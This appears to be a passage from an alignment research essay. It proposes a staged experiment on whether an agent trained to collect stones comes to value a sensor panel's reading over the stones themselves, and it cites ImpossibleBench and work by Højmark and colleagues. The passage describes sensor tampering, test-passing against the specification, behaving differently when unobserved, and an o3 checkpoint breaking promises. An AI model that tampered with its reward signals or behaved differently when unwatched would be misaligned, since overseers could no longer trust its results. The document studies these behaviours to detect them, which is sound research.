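1. **Train the agent on an object.** It learns to bring stones into a vault, where a panel reads "stone" whenever one is present. During training, the stone, the reading and the reward always occur together.
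2. **Check what it values.** Experimenters make copies of the agent and stop them from learning. Each copy chooses between putting one stone where the panel registers it and putting two in a closed drawer where the panel doesn't. The experimenters also move the walls, so that the routes from training no longer work.
3. **Teach it a finer world model.** The original agent reads documents that explain the panel's lens, its wiring, and a switch that makes it read "stone". The documents don't describe what anyone wants or how any agent behaves, and the agent receives no reward at this stage. It then has to predict correctly that flipping the switch leaves the vault empty.
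4. **Offer the object and the signal separately.** The agent can have a stone in the drawer with no reading, or a reading with no stone. It receives no reward for either, and in half of the trials it knows that nobody will see the panel.

If the agent's goal was always about the reading, it should ignore the drawer in step 2. If it has only a habit, it should struggle when the walls move, or make the same choices whatever it has read. If it is tampering deliberately, it should mostly stop when nobody will see the panel. If its goal has been redirected, it should fill the drawer in step 2, explain the panel correctly in step 3, and still choose the reading in step 4, whether or not anyone will see the panel.

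The experimenters need the drawer because they can't offer the false reading at the start. An agent with the old world model might flip the switch because it thought this produced a stone. Telling it otherwise would teach it that readings don't always match the stones, which is the change they want to make in step 3. The drawer tests only whether the agent values stones it can't see. As in the introduction, it can't rule out a goal about the agent's own memory of a stone, which would need a separate test.

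The experiment would also need a comparison group that learns that the switch produces a reading without a stone, but not how the panel works. Suppose 90% of the agents in each group choose the drawer in step 2. If 85% of the comparison group still choose the stone in step 4, but only 40% of the other group do, the finer model has probably changed the goal. If both groups fall to 40%, learning what the switch does may have been enough to redirect the goal. In that case, the step 2 result would be the main evidence against the possibility that the goal was about the reading from the start.

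Coding benchmarks already separate the object from the signal in a similar way. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses ImpossibleBench, where the experimenters alter a task's tests so that no correct solution can pass them. A model that passes must have followed the tests rather than the specification. This behavior corresponds to step 4 without the earlier steps.

The effect of training order should be tested separately. If agents that learn about the panel before they learn to collect stones keep choosing stones, that would support Turner's plan of giving an agent its concepts before its goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such comparisons are practical. It examines agents from over 100 training sequences, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Those sequences varied the agents' training goals, whereas this test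 would vary when agents learn how their sensors work.

Of the experiments described here, the one by Højmark and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a changed world model can redirect a goal. It used documents that describe no model's behaviour to change models' beliefs, then made the models choose between two things that used to go together. But the documents changed the models' beliefs about the preferences of a grader they already knew about, without replacing their account of what a grader or a task consists of.

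Their early attempts also reveal a problem that the stone experiment would share. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must want that style too. Similarly, an agent that reads a lot about the panel might infer that its trainers cared about the panel all along. It would then choose the panel's reading because it had changed its mind about what *they* wanted.

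Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by giving the two authorities opposite preferences in the documents and then swapping those preferences. The stone experiment could do the same by telling some agents that their trainers wanted stones and others that they wanted readings. If each group chooses what it was told the trainers wanted, the agents are trying to please them. If both groups choose the reading, that is evidence for redirection.

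The documents can have other side effects. An early checkpoint of o3 broke its promises much less often after reading documents about honesty, whichever preference they attributed to the grader, probably because they brought honesty to mind. The comparison group in the stone experiment should therefore read about the panel as often as the other groups do.

Højmark and colleagues also don't know how closely the ideas in such documents must match a model's own concepts. They suggest that heavy reinforcement learning could give models concepts that ordinary text can't easily express. The experimenters would then have the same problem as the SmartVault's designers, because they would have to find the agent's concept of a stone before they could tell whether it had changed.
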